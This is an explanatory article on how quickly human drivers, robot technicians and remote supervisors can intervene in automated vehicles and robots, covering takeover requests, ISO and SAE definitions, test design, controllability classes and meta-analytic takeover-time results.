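# How quickly human operators can intervene in automated vehicles and robots: test methods and results

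## What intervention time is and why it matters

Intervention time is the time a person needs to notice that an automated machine may cause harm, work out what is wrong and correct it. Designers of automated cars and robots often rely on such a person, called the operator, who may be a driver behind the wheel, a technician beside a robot arm or a supervisor watching a vehicle by video from another building. The machine keeps moving while the operator reacts, so even an alert and skilled operator can act too late.

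Take a car that is driving itself along a motorway at 108 km/h while its driver reads. A lorry has broken down in the lane ahead, and the car's software has no way of getting round it. A tone sounds, and a message on the dashboard calls for the driver to take the wheel. This signal is a takeover request. (The International Organization for Standardization, ISO, says "request to intervene", and UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, says "transition demand".)

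Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to resume control, and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 80 metres in the average time and nearly 600 metres in the longest mean time.

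### From the hazard to the outcome

Timing starts when the lorry stops in the lane, because from then on the car, left to itself, will reach it. At first the car does not detect the lorry, perhaps because it is beyond the range of the sensors or behind a bend. Once the sensors pick up an object, the software has to classify it as an obstacle and determine that the car cannot handle it before the warning sounds.

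Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report on handovers between cars and drivers, lists the steps in the driver's response that a researcher can time. The driver stops reading, looks up, fixes their gaze on the road ahead, starts to move a hand or a foot, grasps the wheel or touches a pedal, and begins to steer or brake. Some of these steps overlap, and ISO measures the time to each one from the takeover request, not from the previous step. The driver also perceives the lorry, understands that it is the reason for the tone and decides what to do during these steps, but no camera can record exactly when.

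The car then has to respond. Some designs deliberately delay the handover until conditions are safe for manual driving, and ISO excludes that delay from the driver's takeover time. After any such delay, the car still needs time to brake or change course, which depends on its brakes, tyres and mass.

For the operator to prevent the collision, all of this has to fit into the time available:

> detection delay + human response time + machine response time < time from the hazard's appearance to the outcome

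The third term is how long before the expected collision the operator's input must arrive for the manoeuvre to work. For braking, this lead time is shorter than the time the car takes to stop, because a slowing car covers less distance each second than a car at full speed.

The commitment point is the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent a given outcome. For a collision, it is the expected time of impact minus the lead time the intervention needs. Suppose the car will reach the lorry 12 seconds after the lorry stops, the sensors and software take 4 seconds to warn the driver, and a lane change has to begin 3 seconds before impact. The commitment point is then 9 seconds after the lorry stops, which leaves the driver 5 seconds after the warning to begin the lane change.

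A commitment point is specific to one outcome and one manoeuvre. The last moment for braking to a halt may come before or after the last moment for steering round the lorry, and steering does not help if the next lane is full. A driver who misses both moments can still brake and hit the lorry more slowly, which is a different outcome with a later commitment point. ISO has no term for this idea. Its closest measure, which it credits to Gold and colleagues (2013), is the time between the driver's intervention and the last moment when intervening is possible.

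### What the time budget leaves out

The time budget is the time from the takeover request to the system's limit or the expected collision. In the example it is 8 seconds, but the driver has only the first 5 seconds to start steering, because the car needs the last 3 to move clear of the lorry. A driver who first turns the wheel 6 seconds after the tone will therefore hit the lorry, despite acting within the time budget.

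The budget also excludes the 4 seconds before the tone. A slow detector therefore shortens the budget, but its delay does not appear in the figures. An experimenter who fixes the budget in advance implicitly assumes a detector good enough to provide it, so the results apply to a real car only if its detector is as good.

Designers can sometimes warn drivers earlier. ISO sorts system limits by how much notice they allow: the car can announce a motorway exit long in advance, a construction site leaves the driver limited time, and a limit set by the range of the sensors may require the driver to take over immediately. However, Liang and colleagues cite a concern from Huang and Pitts (2022) that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and not respond.

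### First response and effective control

Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event when there is no request, to the driver's first intervention. Researchers disagree about what counts as a first intervention. Some count putting hands back on the wheel or pressing a button to switch to manual driving. Others count only a deliberate input, typically turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input because, they argue, getting hands to the wheel is close to a reflex and varies little between situations. Their choice seems right for safety purposes, since a hand resting on the wheel does not change the car's path. Because studies define the first intervention differently, their published takeover times may cover different intervals.

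Taking over requires more than a deliberate input. Part 2 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), which deals with the design of experiments, gives an example similar to the one above, with an obstacle in the car's lane and another vehicle in the neighbouring lane. The driver has to change lanes ahead of that vehicle or behind it, depending on the gap and the difference in speed. This takes situation awareness, which means knowing what is nearby, what it means and what it is likely to do next. A driver who has just looked up from a book may not have it yet, and may hesitate too long or steer into the other vehicle.

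For this reason ISO adds a second interval, the time the driver needs to carry out the manoeuvre, and compares the sum of the two with the time budget. This second interval largely overlaps with what the timing condition counts as machine response, because the car responds while the driver carries out the manoeuvre. After avoiding the obstacle, the driver still steers or controls speed less steadily than usual for a while. Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver controls the vehicle after intervening. A fast takeover can be of poor quality, for example when a driver wrenches the wheel after one second.

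### What each level of automation requires of the driver

The driver's share of the sequence depends on the level of automation. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems for on-road motor vehicles* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines the usual scale, which runs from 0, no automation, to 5, a car that can drive itself wherever a person could. The operator's role changes most at levels 2, 3 and 4.

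At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and spot the lorry. The system may switch itself off just as it sounds a warning, or without any warning. UN Regulation 171 on driver control assistance leaves responsibility with the driver because such systems assist with driving but do not completely take it over.

At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself within set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. SAE (2021) compares this to responding to a fire alarm, which people notice without having monitored it. The car must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, but SAE leaves the exact time to regulators and manufacturers. The driver must also respond to obvious vehicle failures, even without a request.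 For example, SAE expects the driver to act if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, but not to notice if the glass drops out of a wing mirror.

At Level 4 (high automation), the car drives itself within set conditions and handles problems without human help. A person in the driver's seat is a passenger. The car may offer that person control, but safety does not depend on their taking it. Designers may prevent a takeover altogether, because an unprepared human could make a crash more likely.

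The levels describe the role that a design assigns to a person, and people do not always play it. ISO and SAE still consider someone who neglects the road at Level 2 to be the driver. The Level 2 sequence is meant to be short because the driver should already be looking ahead, but a driver distracted by a phone behaves as if at Level 3, without the warning and extra seconds that Level 3 would provide. This concern remains even as more capable systems arrive. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, urged regulators not to underestimate the demands on users who have to supervise.

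### When no warning comes

A takeover request gives the sequence a clear starting point and alerts the operator that something is wrong. Without a warning, the operator has to notice the problem unaided.

A silent failure is an automation error or limit that the system does not announce. In an example from ISO, a Level 2 car drives through roadworks and follows lane markings that are no longer valid. The car does not detect an error, so it sounds no warning tone. The driver has to see the car drifting towards the wrong line, judge that it will not correct itself, and take over. Because detection depends on the driver instead of the car, the delay before the error is detected can last as long as the driver is inattentive.

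It is also much harder to time. For these cases, ISO defines a "decision time", which runs from when the driver detects the failure to when they decide to switch the automation off. This excludes the time the driver takes to notice the failure, which may well be longer than everything that follows. Timing from the critical event, such as the moment the car starts to follow the wrong line, includes it.

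### When the driver does not respond

Drivers sometimes fail to respond to a request to take over because they are asleep, ill or distracted. A minimum risk manoeuvre is an automatic manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, that the vehicle carries out when the driver does not respond or a severe failure occurs. A Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop whenever it needs to. ISO and SAE do not require this of a Level 3 car, which may be able to do so only in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder beside it. If a Level 3 driver does not respond to a request and the car stops in its own path, they call this a "failure mitigation strategy" rather than a minimum risk manoeuvre.

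Stopping lowers the risk but does not remove it, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle for the traffic behind. The automatic stop also has its own commitment point, the latest moment at which the car can start braking and still stop short of the lorry. A gentle stop needs more road than a hard one, so its commitment point comes earlier. If that point comes before the driver's last chance to swerve, the system has to start braking before then, which leaves the driver less time to intervene.

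### A driver, a technician and a remote supervisor

Sitting in the driver's seat helps an operator because the controls are within reach, the view is direct, and the operator can feel the car pull or brake.

A technician who programs or repairs an industrial robot may stand within reach of its arm. There is usually no takeover request, so the first sign of trouble is the arm moving when it should be still or continuing past the point where it should have stopped. The technician then only has to press or release a switch, or step back. Unlike a driver, the technician has no lane to choose or steering to steady, so this first response is nearly the whole intervention. But the arm may be less than a metre away from the technician, and it keeps moving after the switch opens until the brakes hold it. A natural measure is therefore the overrun distance, which is how far a robot moves past its expected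 stopping point before a person stops it.

A remote supervisor sees the scene slightly late over a data link, and any command is delayed again on the way back, so intervention takes longer. The supervisor also loses the sense of touch and cannot feel, for example, a tyre burst. This makes SAE's condition for a remote fallback hard to meet: in a driverless Level 3 vehicle, the remote person must be receptive to evident vehicle failures as well as to requests to intervene.

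Some remote operators, though, face no deadline. SAE separates remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person gives the vehicle information or advice and the vehicle does all the driving. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops because it detects an object that seems too large to drive over. The remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Because the vehicle has already stopped, a slow answer delays its passengers but does not bring them closer to hitting the object.

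## How intervention tests are designed and scored

Most figures for intervention time come from takeover experiments. A volunteer rides in a simulated or real automated car, something goes wrong, and researchers record what the volunteer does and when. The results depend heavily on the set-up. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites one experiment in which participants had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car started a 60-second countdown, so participants had no reason to hurry and took over after 19.8 seconds on average.

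ISO/TR 21959-2 (2020), Part 2 of *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving*, describes factors that can affect a takeover and how researchers can control them so that their results can be compared with those of other studies. It is a guide and sets no pass/fail criteria for cars, such as a maximum takeover time or a minimum success rate. It also deliberately gives no rules for designing the cars.

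### One participant's drive

Suppose a research team wants to know how drivers cope with the broken-down lorry from the earlier example when the time budget is 8 seconds.

Each participant first answers questions about their driving and any automated systems they have used. The team then explains what the car can do, where its limits are and what the driver has to do. Participants already have ideas from the news, manuals, car dealers and their own cars, and some of these are wrong. Giving everyone the same briefing reduces the differences in what they believe but does not remove them, and ISO cites conflicting evidence on how much instructions affect takeovers. The team also fixes the position of the seat and steering wheel, because a driver who has moved the seat back and reclined it may need extra time to return to a driving posture.

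After the participant has practised, the car drives itself along a motorway for perhaps 20 minutes while the participant does a non-driving task. Some teams choose everyday tasks, such as reading the news or typing an email, and others use artificial ones, such as picking out the odd circle on a touchscreen or recalling a number from several places back in a spoken list. Other laboratories can reproduce the visual or memory load of an artificial task. However, participants may have no urge to continue such a task after the tone, whereas a driver halfway through an email may want to finish the sentence before taking over.

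Long, dull drives also make people drowsy, and according to ISO this happens faster in simulators than on real roads. Researchers can ask participants to sleep a set number of hours and schedule every session for the same time of day, but they cannot control drowsiness precisely. So they also measure it, for example by asking participants to rate their sleepiness or by filming how long their eyes stay closed.

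Before the test, researchers choose the car's speed, the time budget, the traffic density and whether the next lane is free. These choices should depend on the purpose of the experiment. ISO's guide treats routine handovers separately from takeovers at a system limit. A motorway exit suits a study of routine handovers, but handling it well does not show that a participant could avoid a lorry that appears in their path.

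A hazard such as a lorry must not come into view before the takeover tone. Otherwise a participant who glances up will respond to the hazard, and researchers timing from the tone will be using the wrong starting point. Zhang and colleagues excluded 16 publications because participants had met two such cues at different times. In one, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the takeover request.

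ISO describes the transition as a sequence of phases, which the team can use to decide what the simulated car should do next. A simulated Level 3 car should keep driving until the participant intervenes or a minimum risk manoeuvre begins. But if a simulated Level 2 car kept steering after the tone, it would give participants help that a real one might not. ISO has a separate model for transitions that the driver must start without a request, which are harder to time.

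Cameras record the participant's eyes and hands throughout, and sensors record the steering wheel, the pedals and the car's path. Researchers use these recordings to calculate takeover time and assess takeover quality, for example by the shortest time to collision or how much the car drifts within its lane.

### Simulators, test tracks, hidden drivers and public roads

The most informative test event would involve a real lorry on a motorway, but researchers could not responsibly stage one. ISO calls this the realism-to-safety trade-off.

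In a driving simulator, a collision hurts no one, and every participant can meet the same lorry at the same distance with the same cars alongside. Almost all the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used simulators, though these differed in realism, and only some moved to imitate the forces of braking and turning. Because participants know they cannot be hurt, they may be slower to put down a book than they would be at 108 km/h on a real road, or more willing to swerve violently. Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

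On a test track, the participant feels a real car brake and sees a real obstacle, usually a soft dummy that the car can hit without injuring anyone, and the researchers still control the timing. But a closed track has little or no other traffic, so participants who see a large foam object on it can easily guess what is coming. Some researchers combine track and simulator testing by having the participant drive a real car on an empty track while a display shows simulated traffic and obstacles.

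In a Wizard of Oz study, the participant sits in a car that seems to drive itself, while a hidden person drives it with a second set of controls. This lets researchers study how people behave in an automated car before anyone has built one that works. The study can also take place in ordinary traffic, because the hidden driver can step in if the participant does nothing. However, the hidden driver needs time to react too, so researchers cannot safely stage a near-collision on a public motorway. The hidden driver may also brake and keep distance differently from the software they are imitating.

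Tests of automated cars on public roads have the most realistic traffic and consequences, and can be large. In the L3Pilot project, more than 750 people tested 70 vehicles in seven countries, according to the *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) from EUCAR, the car industry's European research association. But researchers have to wait for critical events, which differ in speed, traffic and warning. A road test can show how drivers usually respond to requests, but it may include few or no cases like the lorry.

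No single test setting reliably measures how quickly drivers intervene in an emergency. A sensible programme would test dangerous cases in simulators, then check whether drivers respond to milder cases on a track or road much as they do in the simulator.

### When to stop the clock

Zhang and colleagues describe four response times that researchers commonly measure from the takeover request:

- the first glance away from the non-driving task
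- eyes on the road
- hands on the wheel
- the driver's intervention, which gives the takeover time

Many researchers identify the intervention using the thresholds given earlier, 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel. These exclude small accidental movements, such as a knock to the wheel as the driver takes hold of it.

Suppose a participant looks up from a tablet 0.6 seconds after the tone, sees the road at 0.9 seconds and holds the wheel at 1.6 seconds. She then checks the next lane and turns the wheel past 2 degrees at 3.4 seconds. All four times are correct, but the car begins to avoid the lorry only at 3.4 seconds. An engineer who used 1.6 seconds as the takeover time would underestimate it by more than half. At 108 km/h, the car travels 54 metres in the 1.8 seconds between the two times.

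The choice of marker can also change whether a comparison finds an effect. ISO's guide describes an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues (2016) in which reading a news text or watching a video did not affect how soon drivers grasped the wheel after the request, but did make their steering significantly less steady afterwards.

A driver who reaches the two-degree steering threshold has steered deliberately, but may not have steered nearly enough to clear the lorry. Some drivers also brake lightly at first and hard only later. An experiment about preventing collisions therefore needs to record how strongly the driver acts and whether the car avoids the obstacle.

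### Surprise and practice

Surprise is hard to reproduce in an experiment because participants in a study of automated driving probably expect something to happen within the hour, while a driver on a real road may go months without an urgent takeover request.

After the first takeover event, participants know what to expect. Zhang and colleagues found shorter mean takeover times when participants had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They also cite a model by Gold, Happee and Bengler, based on six simulator experiments, in which repetition was one of the few significant predictors of takeover time.

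Avoiding practice effects requires many more participants. Suppose a team wants to compare three traffic densities, each with and without a phone call, using 20 people in each of the six conditions. If each participant experiences only one event, the team needs 120 people. If each goes through all six conditions, it needs only 20, but five out of every six takeovers come from people with practice. Varying the order of the conditions makes the comparison fairer because each condition gets an equal share of practised drivers, but the average still does not apply to a surprised driver. The team has to report the first event separately to show how surprised drivers respond.

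ISO's guide cites evidence that a short period of use helps drivers understand a system's limits and take over better. Long use with few or no handovers, however, can make them trust the system too much, which can worsen their takeovers. Frequent handovers might keep them more alert, but may also lead them to stop using the system. Most experiments are too short to create the overconfidence of a driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year, so they probably overstate how well that driver would take over, although the lack of real danger in a simulator may have the opposite effect on results.

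### Slow drivers and missing responses

No driver can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but some take many seconds. Takeover times are therefore right-skewed, meaning that most are close together and a few are much longer. The long times raise the mean above the median, the time within which half of the drivers respond. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher in 14 studies that reported both.

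A time budget based on the mean would fail many drivers. Liang and colleagues tabulate a result from Körber and colleagues (2016) for young drivers with no non-driving task in medium traffic. They took 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. To estimate how long the slowest drivers need, it is necessary to assume a shape for the distribution. A lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice because it allows no times below zero and has a long tail on the right. In such a distribution, the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. If μ is the mean of those logarithms and σ their standard deviation, then:

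> σ² = ln(1 + (1.44 ÷ 3.32)²) ≈ 0.172, so σ ≈ 0.415
>
> μ = ln(3.32) − σ² ÷ 2 ≈ 1.114
>
> median = e^μ ≈ 3.0 seconds
>
> 95th percentile = e^(μ + 1.645σ) ≈ 6.0 seconds
>
> 99th percentile = e^(μ + 2.326σ) ≈ 8.0 seconds

On this assumption, one driver in 20 needs more than 6 seconds and one in 100 needs more than 8. In the lorry example, the driver had 5 seconds to start steering. The mean of 3.32 seconds is well below that limit, but about 12% of drivers would be too late. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the 99th percentile at only 6.7 seconds and would imply that about 1% of drivers respond before the request.

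The 8-second figure is much less certain than the median. Liang and colleagues class this scenario as highly urgent, which for an impending collision means a time budget of 8 seconds or less. A participant who needed longer than the budget would have hit the obstacle first, so the experiment could not have recorded such a time. Many of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' collection also had only about 20 participants, and a random group of 20 has an 18% chance of including anyone from the slowest 1%. The estimate applies only to drivers with nothing else to do, in one kind of traffic.

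Participants who never respond can distort the results. Suppose 18 out of 20 participants take over in 3 seconds on average, while the other two keep reading until the crash. Those two have no takeover time, so a researcher who averages the recorded times will report 3 seconds and leave out the 10% failure rate. It is better to report the failures separately and rank those two participants as slower than everyone else, which still allows the researcher to calculate a median for all 20, but not a mean.

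### Controllability classes

An engineer who relies on the driver to prevent harm needs to know what share of drivers will do so, which a mean takeover time does not show. Controllability, the likelihood that the people involved can avoid harm after a malfunction, is a closer measure, and carmakers have a standard for rating it.

That standard is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could avoid it. Together, these ratings determine how strict the system's safety requirements must be. If engineers overestimate the driver's ability to avoid the event, they may build in too little protection against the fault.

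ISO (2018) defines four controllability classes and illustrates them with examples:

| Class | Share of average drivers or other road users who can avoid harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | controllable in general | The radio suddenly gets louder, and the driver stays on course |
| C1 | more than 99% | The steering column locks as the car pulls away, and the driver brakes |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | The car loses drive power in a hard bend, and the driver stays on course |
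| C3 | less than 90% | The brakes fail, and the driver has to steer around obstacles |

Another C3 example is a highly automated function whose driver is "not in the loop", meaning not following what the car does. ISO expects that this driver will not try to keep the car on its path. Engineers can assign C3 without evidence because they are assuming no controllability, and they need evidence only when they want to rely on the driver.

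ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and the lorry example may not involve one. If the lorry is beyond the sensors' range, every component may be working as designed. Weitzel (2013), in *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions*, argues that engineers can still use the same kind of test for such cases, since the driver faces much the same situation either way. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) This is convincing for the test, but the standard's limits on hardware failure rates are harder to apply, because a sensor's blind spots depend on where and how people drive.

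### How engineers test controllability

ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), a voluntary code from the European carmakers' association, gives three ways to obtain final proof of controllability. A panel of experts from different fields can assess the system, ordinary drivers can try it without knowing what will happen, or the development team can recommend approval directly. The code covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible throughout, which excludes Level 3 cars. EUCAR's 2022 code is its successor for automated driving.

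In a test with ordinary drivers, each run is scored as a pass or a fail, typically by whether the driver avoids a crash. No one has to actually crash because, as Weitzel explains, the researchers need to observe the driver only up to the commitment point for that collision. If the driver has acted by then, they check whether the action was strong enough and of the right kind. If the driver has not acted, the run fails, and the researchers can calculate how severe the crash would have been.

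The event has to be urgent enough for the driver to see a reason to act, but must leave enough time for the action to succeed. No driver could avoid a lorry that appeared half a second before impact, and almost every driver would avoid one that appeared a minute ahead, so neither test would distinguish a good warning from a bad one.

Consumer tests can use the same approach. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings in Europe, graded Level 2 systems separately in 2018 and 2020. Its 2020 grades covered both the car's assistance and how well it keeps the driver engaged. Wiggerich set out to develop a standard procedure that links driver engagement more directly to safety by testing whether drivers can control the car at system limits where accidents are likely.

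### Why 20 participants, and why 20 may not be enough

ISO 26262 accepts a test as justification for a C2 rating if it has 20 valid data sets per scenario and all 20 pass, a rule that comes from the code of practice. According to the standard, 20 passes demonstrate at least 85% controllability with 95% confidence.

The calculation is short. Suppose that only 85% of drivers can control the situation. The chance that one randomly chosen driver passes is 0.85, and the chance that 20 in a row pass is 0.85 multiplied by itself 20 times:

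> 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039

A result this good would therefore occur less than 4% of the time if the true rate were 85%, and even less often if it were lower. Since 4% is below the usual limit of 5%, the researchers can reject the idea that the true rate is 85% or less. For any other success rate p, the number of participants n who must all pass is:

> n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

A single failure raises the number considerably:

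| Success rate to demonstrate at 95% confidence | Participants needed if all pass | Participants needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A C2 rating requires that at least 90% of drivers can control the situation. Proving this statistically would take 29 passes without a failure, but ISO accepts 20 as adequate evidence. This is somewhat reasonable because the test is hard to pass. If 95% of drivers can control the situation, a group of 20 has only a 36% chance of passing without a failure. If 99% can, the chance is still only 82%.

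This protection depends on running the test only once. Even if only 85% of drivers can cope, a carmaker that keeps testing new groups has an 18% chance of passing within five attempts. The calculation also assumes 20 different people who represent the drivers who will use the car. Five employees who each drive the scenario four times would produce 20 results but far less evidence, because the results would reflect only five people's habits and most of the runs would benefit from practice. A pass applies only to the scenario tested. Drivers who can avoid a lorry in light traffic may not manage it with a car alongside.

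For C1, the carmaker would need 299 passes without a failure in each scenario, and would need to repeat the test after any redesign that could affect the result. Even if 99.9% of drivers could cope, the test would fail about a quarter of the time. ISO 26262 says that testing for C1 may not be feasible and allows expert judgement instead, so engineers can assign C1, the class that relies most on the driver, without testing any drivers.

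## How long drivers take to respond to a takeover request

In published experiments, drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to respond to a takeover request or a critical event, a figure Zhang and colleagues calculated from 129 studies. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles in 2026 but did not calculate a new average because they thought repeating the existing meta-analyses would add little. They also found no agreement on a single takeover time that applies to every situation. The reasons takeover times differ are more useful to a designer than the average.

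### What the average includes

Zhang and colleagues searched for experiments between October 2016 and December 2018. They included theses, technical reports and conference posters as well as journal articles, to reduce the risk of missing results that journals had not published. An experiment, described in English or German, had to meet these conditions:

- The car drove itself at Level 2 or above, with the driver's hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals.
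- The driver took over by braking, steering or pressing a button.
- The driver responded to a takeover request or to a critical event, but not to both at different moments.
- The publication gave the mean or median time from that cue to the intervention, or enough information to calculate it.

Of 299 publications that looked relevant, 119 qualified. Most of the others contained no measurements of takeover time. The 119 publications described 129 experiments, which involved 4,556 participants and produced 520 average takeover times.

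Each of the 520 "takeover cases" that Liang and colleagues count is the mean or median for a group of participants in one condition, not a single driver's response, so an experiment with six conditions could supply six cases. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report therefore describes how much the group averages differ, and individual drivers differ more than that.

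Zhang and colleagues weighted each group's average equally, because otherwise a few studies with more than 100 participants would have dominated the result. This is sensible for finding out what affects takeover time, but it makes the overall average depend on which situations researchers chose to test, and those were mostly emergencies. Of the 492 conditions whose urgency Zhang and colleagues could rate, 295 were highly urgent, with an average takeover time of 2.25 seconds. The 114 conditions of medium urgency averaged 3.03 seconds, and the 83 of low urgency averaged 3.95 seconds. If researchers had tested equal numbers of each, the overall average would have been about 3.1 seconds.

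The average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and it excludes drivers who never responded, so it is not a minimum safe time. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe. They also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so a condition that slows the average driver tends to slow the slowest drivers by more.

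### Separating one cause from another

When researchers compared conditions with and without a takeover request within the same experiment, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster on average with the request. Across different experiments, however, the average takeover time was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), probably because experiments without a request tended to involve Level 2 cars, whose drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

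Zhang and colleagues therefore analysed the data in three ways. First, they averaged the differences in response time, in seconds, between pairs of conditions from the same experiment that differed in one respect, such as whether the driver held a device. These comparisons are the best evidence of cause and effect, but each uses only 4 to 17 studies. With fewer than six studies, their statistical test cannot reach the usual 5% significance level, even if every study finds a difference in the same direction.

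They also calculated how 18 features of the experiments correlated with takeover time across all 520 averages. This uses far more data but is open to the kind of error just described. Finally, they fitted a regression model that estimates several effects at once and allows some laboratories to record generally longer times than others. Leaving out the terms for missing information, the model is:

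> ln(takeover time) = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3 or above) − 0.213 (sound) − 0.180 (vibration) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (handheld device) − 0.466 (high urgency) − 0.219 (medium urgency) + 0.182 (other road users)

Each item in brackets equals 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. For a Level 3 driver who is watching a film on a fixed screen and hears a tone shortly before a collision, with no other traffic to consider, the terms add up to 0.766, which gives an estimate of e^0.766, or about 2.15 seconds. The table shows how the estimate changes when one condition changes, next to the closest comparison from within experiments.

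| Change | Model estimate, starting from 2.15 s | Average difference within experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Low urgency instead of high | 3.43 s | +1.35 s (long time budget instead of short) |
| Medium urgency instead of high | 2.75 s | not compared |
| Driver holds a device | 2.71 s | +1.33 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s | −0.29 s |
| No sound in the warning | 2.66 s | +1.41 s (visual warning instead of sound) |
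| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s | not compared |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s | +0.49 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 or above | 1.62 s | not compared |
| Second takeover instead of first | not in the model | −1.00 s |

The model uses logarithms, so its effects are percentage changes in takeover time. Holding a device lengthens the takeover time by 26%, which is 0.56 seconds in the urgent example and 0.89 seconds when urgency is low.

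The model leaves a great deal of variation between studies unexplained. It estimates the variance between studies at 0.136 on the logarithmic scale, so about a third of studies would have a mean below 1.5 seconds or above 3.1 seconds under the conditions of the 2.15-second example. These differences are as large as most of the effects in the table. Driving speed, the loudness of the tone and tiredness, which Zhang and colleagues did not include in the model, could all contribute.

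### Being able to respond fast and choosing to

The two experiments mentioned in the previous section show how much urgency affects response time. The stop sign experiment (De Winter et al., 2016) had one signal and one correct response. The mean response time was 0.87 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 seconds, so the mean is close to a measure of how fast people can move. In the countdown experiment (Politis et al., 2018), the mean was 19.8 seconds and the standard deviation 9.3 seconds. Those drivers took longer because they had no reason to hurry.

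Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between how quickly drivers can respond and how motivated they are to do so, as Summala (2000) did for braking in ordinary cars. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* describes 26 drivers who handed control to the car and took it back with no emergency, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car in between. They took substantially longer to resume control than drivers in earlier published research, most of which studied urgent situations.

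Takeover time tends to increase with the time budget. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) in which the mean was 1.14 seconds for budgets of 3 seconds, 2.05 for 4 seconds, 2.69 for 6 seconds and 3.04 for 7 seconds. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, found the same pattern in 36 simulator studies. Some experiments, however, found shorter times with longer budgets. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), tabulated by Liang and colleagues, mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds for budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Clark and Feng (2017) found slightly shorter times with a budget of 7.5 seconds than with 4.5.

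Motivation may explain only part of the increase. If participants need longer than the time budget, they crash before researchers can record a response time, so short budgets lower the average recorded time even if nobody hurries.

Takeover times from unhurried drivers overstate how much time drivers need, because these drivers could have responded sooner. Times from emergencies can be too short to design for, since some drivers under pressure brake or steer dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average takeover time should not necessarily be a design goal. They recommend giving drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect hazards from further away.

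### What the driver is doing with their hands and eyes

Holding a device had one of the largest effects on takeover time in every analysis. The driver has to put the phone or tablet down, or at least free one hand, before reaching for the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite their own experiment, in which moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request, especially when the arms had far to travel. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices when an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a fixed or head-up display as a safer alternative.

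Visual tasks that leave the hands free have a much smaller effect, adding 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. The driver has to look up and find the hazard, but the eyes move faster than the arms. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, likewise found that tasks that occupied the eyes and mind lengthened takeover time, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened it more.

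The evidence on purely mental distraction is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of listening or memory tasks, while Liang and colleagues conclude that demanding mental tasks in particular tend to lengthen takeover time. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), tabulated by Liang and colleagues, a phone conversation added about 0.15 seconds on average across six combinations of age group and traffic density. An experiment with 20 participants can easily miss an effect this small.

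Traffic affected response time more than the conversation did. Drivers took about 0.8 seconds longer to respond with 10 to 20 vehicles per kilometre of lane than with 10 or fewer, but only another 0.1 seconds longer in denser traffic. A driver on an empty road can swerve as soon as they see the obstacle, but a driver with cars alongside has to look for a gap first. Looking for a gap probably takes about as long whether the next lane is fairly busy or very busy.

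In the regression model, Level 2 drivers, who should already be watching the road, respond about half a second faster than Level 3 drivers. The model controls for visual tasks, handheld devices and urgency, but only in broad categories, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences in these factors explain part of the gap.

### What practice does to the average

Drivers responded about a second faster to their second takeover request than to their first. They also responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, for instance when requests came at regular intervals or the weather was getting worse. A driver who expects the alert tone does not have to work out what it means, and may already have put down their tablet.

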